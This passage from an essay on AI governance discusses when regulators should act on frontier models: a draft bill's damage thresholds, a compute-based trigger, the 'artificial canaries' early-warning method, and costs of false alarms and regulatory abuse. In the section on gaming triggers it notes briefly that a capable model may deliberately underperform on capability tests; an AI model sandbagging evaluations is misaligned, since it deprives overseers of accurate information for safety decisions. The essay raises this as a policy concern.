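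A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress has an even later trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If blocking the model cost its developer and users $100 million, the cost-loss rule would justify blocking it once the chance of a billion-dollar loss reached 10 percent. A court might well want much stronger evidence before calling a risk imminent. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says they would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

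Other triggers depend on what goes into a model. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer knows that number before training ends, so it can give early notice. But according to Anthropic's Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computing than that, so this trigger could miss them.

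### Artificial canaries

Coal miners once carried canaries because bad air affected the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed looking for AI capabilities that could give a similar early warning. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some major change, such as AI that matches an average adult at most economically useful thinking. They then draw an arrow from one milestone to another when progress on the first allows progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, or the single bottlenecks that hold back something important.

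They tried this on Cremer's interviews with 25 experts, although they, not the experts, drew the arrows. They found three candidates. The first was the ability to form separate, abstract representations and combine them, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that aren't visible, such as another person's intentions.

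The map was only an illustration, so it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast. But experts can still argue about when, or even whether, models passed these milestones, so the milestones are not much use as warning signs. Models now handle grammar and much mathematical reasoning, so they have presumably acquired something like the first ability, but there was no agreed test to establish when. Flexible memory is more doubtful. The July agents left each other notes and built on them, but Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind a system that keeps learning and revises what it already knows.

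Their other example, election manipulation, had a bottleneck that was easier to observe. They assumed for illustration that people abandoned conversations with political bots because the bots talked badly. Language models have removed that obstacle. This makes manipulation easier, but we cannot infer from it, or from any vulnerability indicator, how many votes anyone will change.

Coding has worked more like an early warning than any of the three candidates, because Claude was writing some of Anthropic's code well before it led much of the research. This order makes sense because automated research needs working code, though it is easier to see in hindsight. It supports watching a measurable skill that other skills depend on.

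Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method needs a time lag between one milestone and the next. Suppose the dangerous ability arrives three doublings after the canary and a response takes 12 months. With a doubling time of 7 months, there are 9 months to spare. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the response comes about a month too late. Cremer and Whittlestone also hoped that canaries would prompt public debate, which is worth having but makes decisions take longer.

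They recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, since unnecessary monitoring does less harm than a missed warning. The cost-loss rule supports this as long as the canary leads only to monitoring. They also warn that a good map of the route to advanced AI could help developers get there sooner.

### The case against early triggers

Early triggers delay useful things. If a government holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, some patients lose a treatment, and nobody can identify them afterwards. These losses belong in C, but officials may leave them out, because the public blames a regulator for a disaster more readily than for a missing cure. This objection is strongest against long halts and much weaker against a day's pause or an outside review.

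False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later alerts. In the monitoring example, about ten false alerts arrive for every correct one. If each false alert makes staff 10 percent less likely to respond to the next, only 35 percent will respond to the eleventh. The alarm then prevents about a third of the loss it used to, so an action that was worth taking at a probability of 2 percent is now worth taking only at nearly 6 percent. It may help to tell staff in advance that most alerts will be false, and to reserve disruptive responses for alerts that a second check confirms.

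A fixed trigger gives people a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and put its effort into better algorithms. The FRONTIER Act counts later substantial modifications of a model as well as the original training run, which closes one loophole but still lets developers stay below the trigger by improving their algorithms. Capability triggers are harder to avoid by changing the training budget, but companies often run the tests themselves, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. Using several measures makes gaming harder but produces more false alarms if any one of them can set off the response.

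The most serious objection to a low trigger for government action is that someone may abuse it. An official who can halt a model on weak evidence can also do so to punish a company that criticised the government, or to help its competitor. Anthropic's narrow list of risks would limit such abuse but would also delay action. Another option is to allow short halts on weak evidence and make them expire unless an independent evaluator finds grounds to continue. A 30-day halt lasts about a quarter of the current doubling time. It would still be expensive for a company about to release a product, and a court would need the power to stop a hostile official from issuing one order after another.
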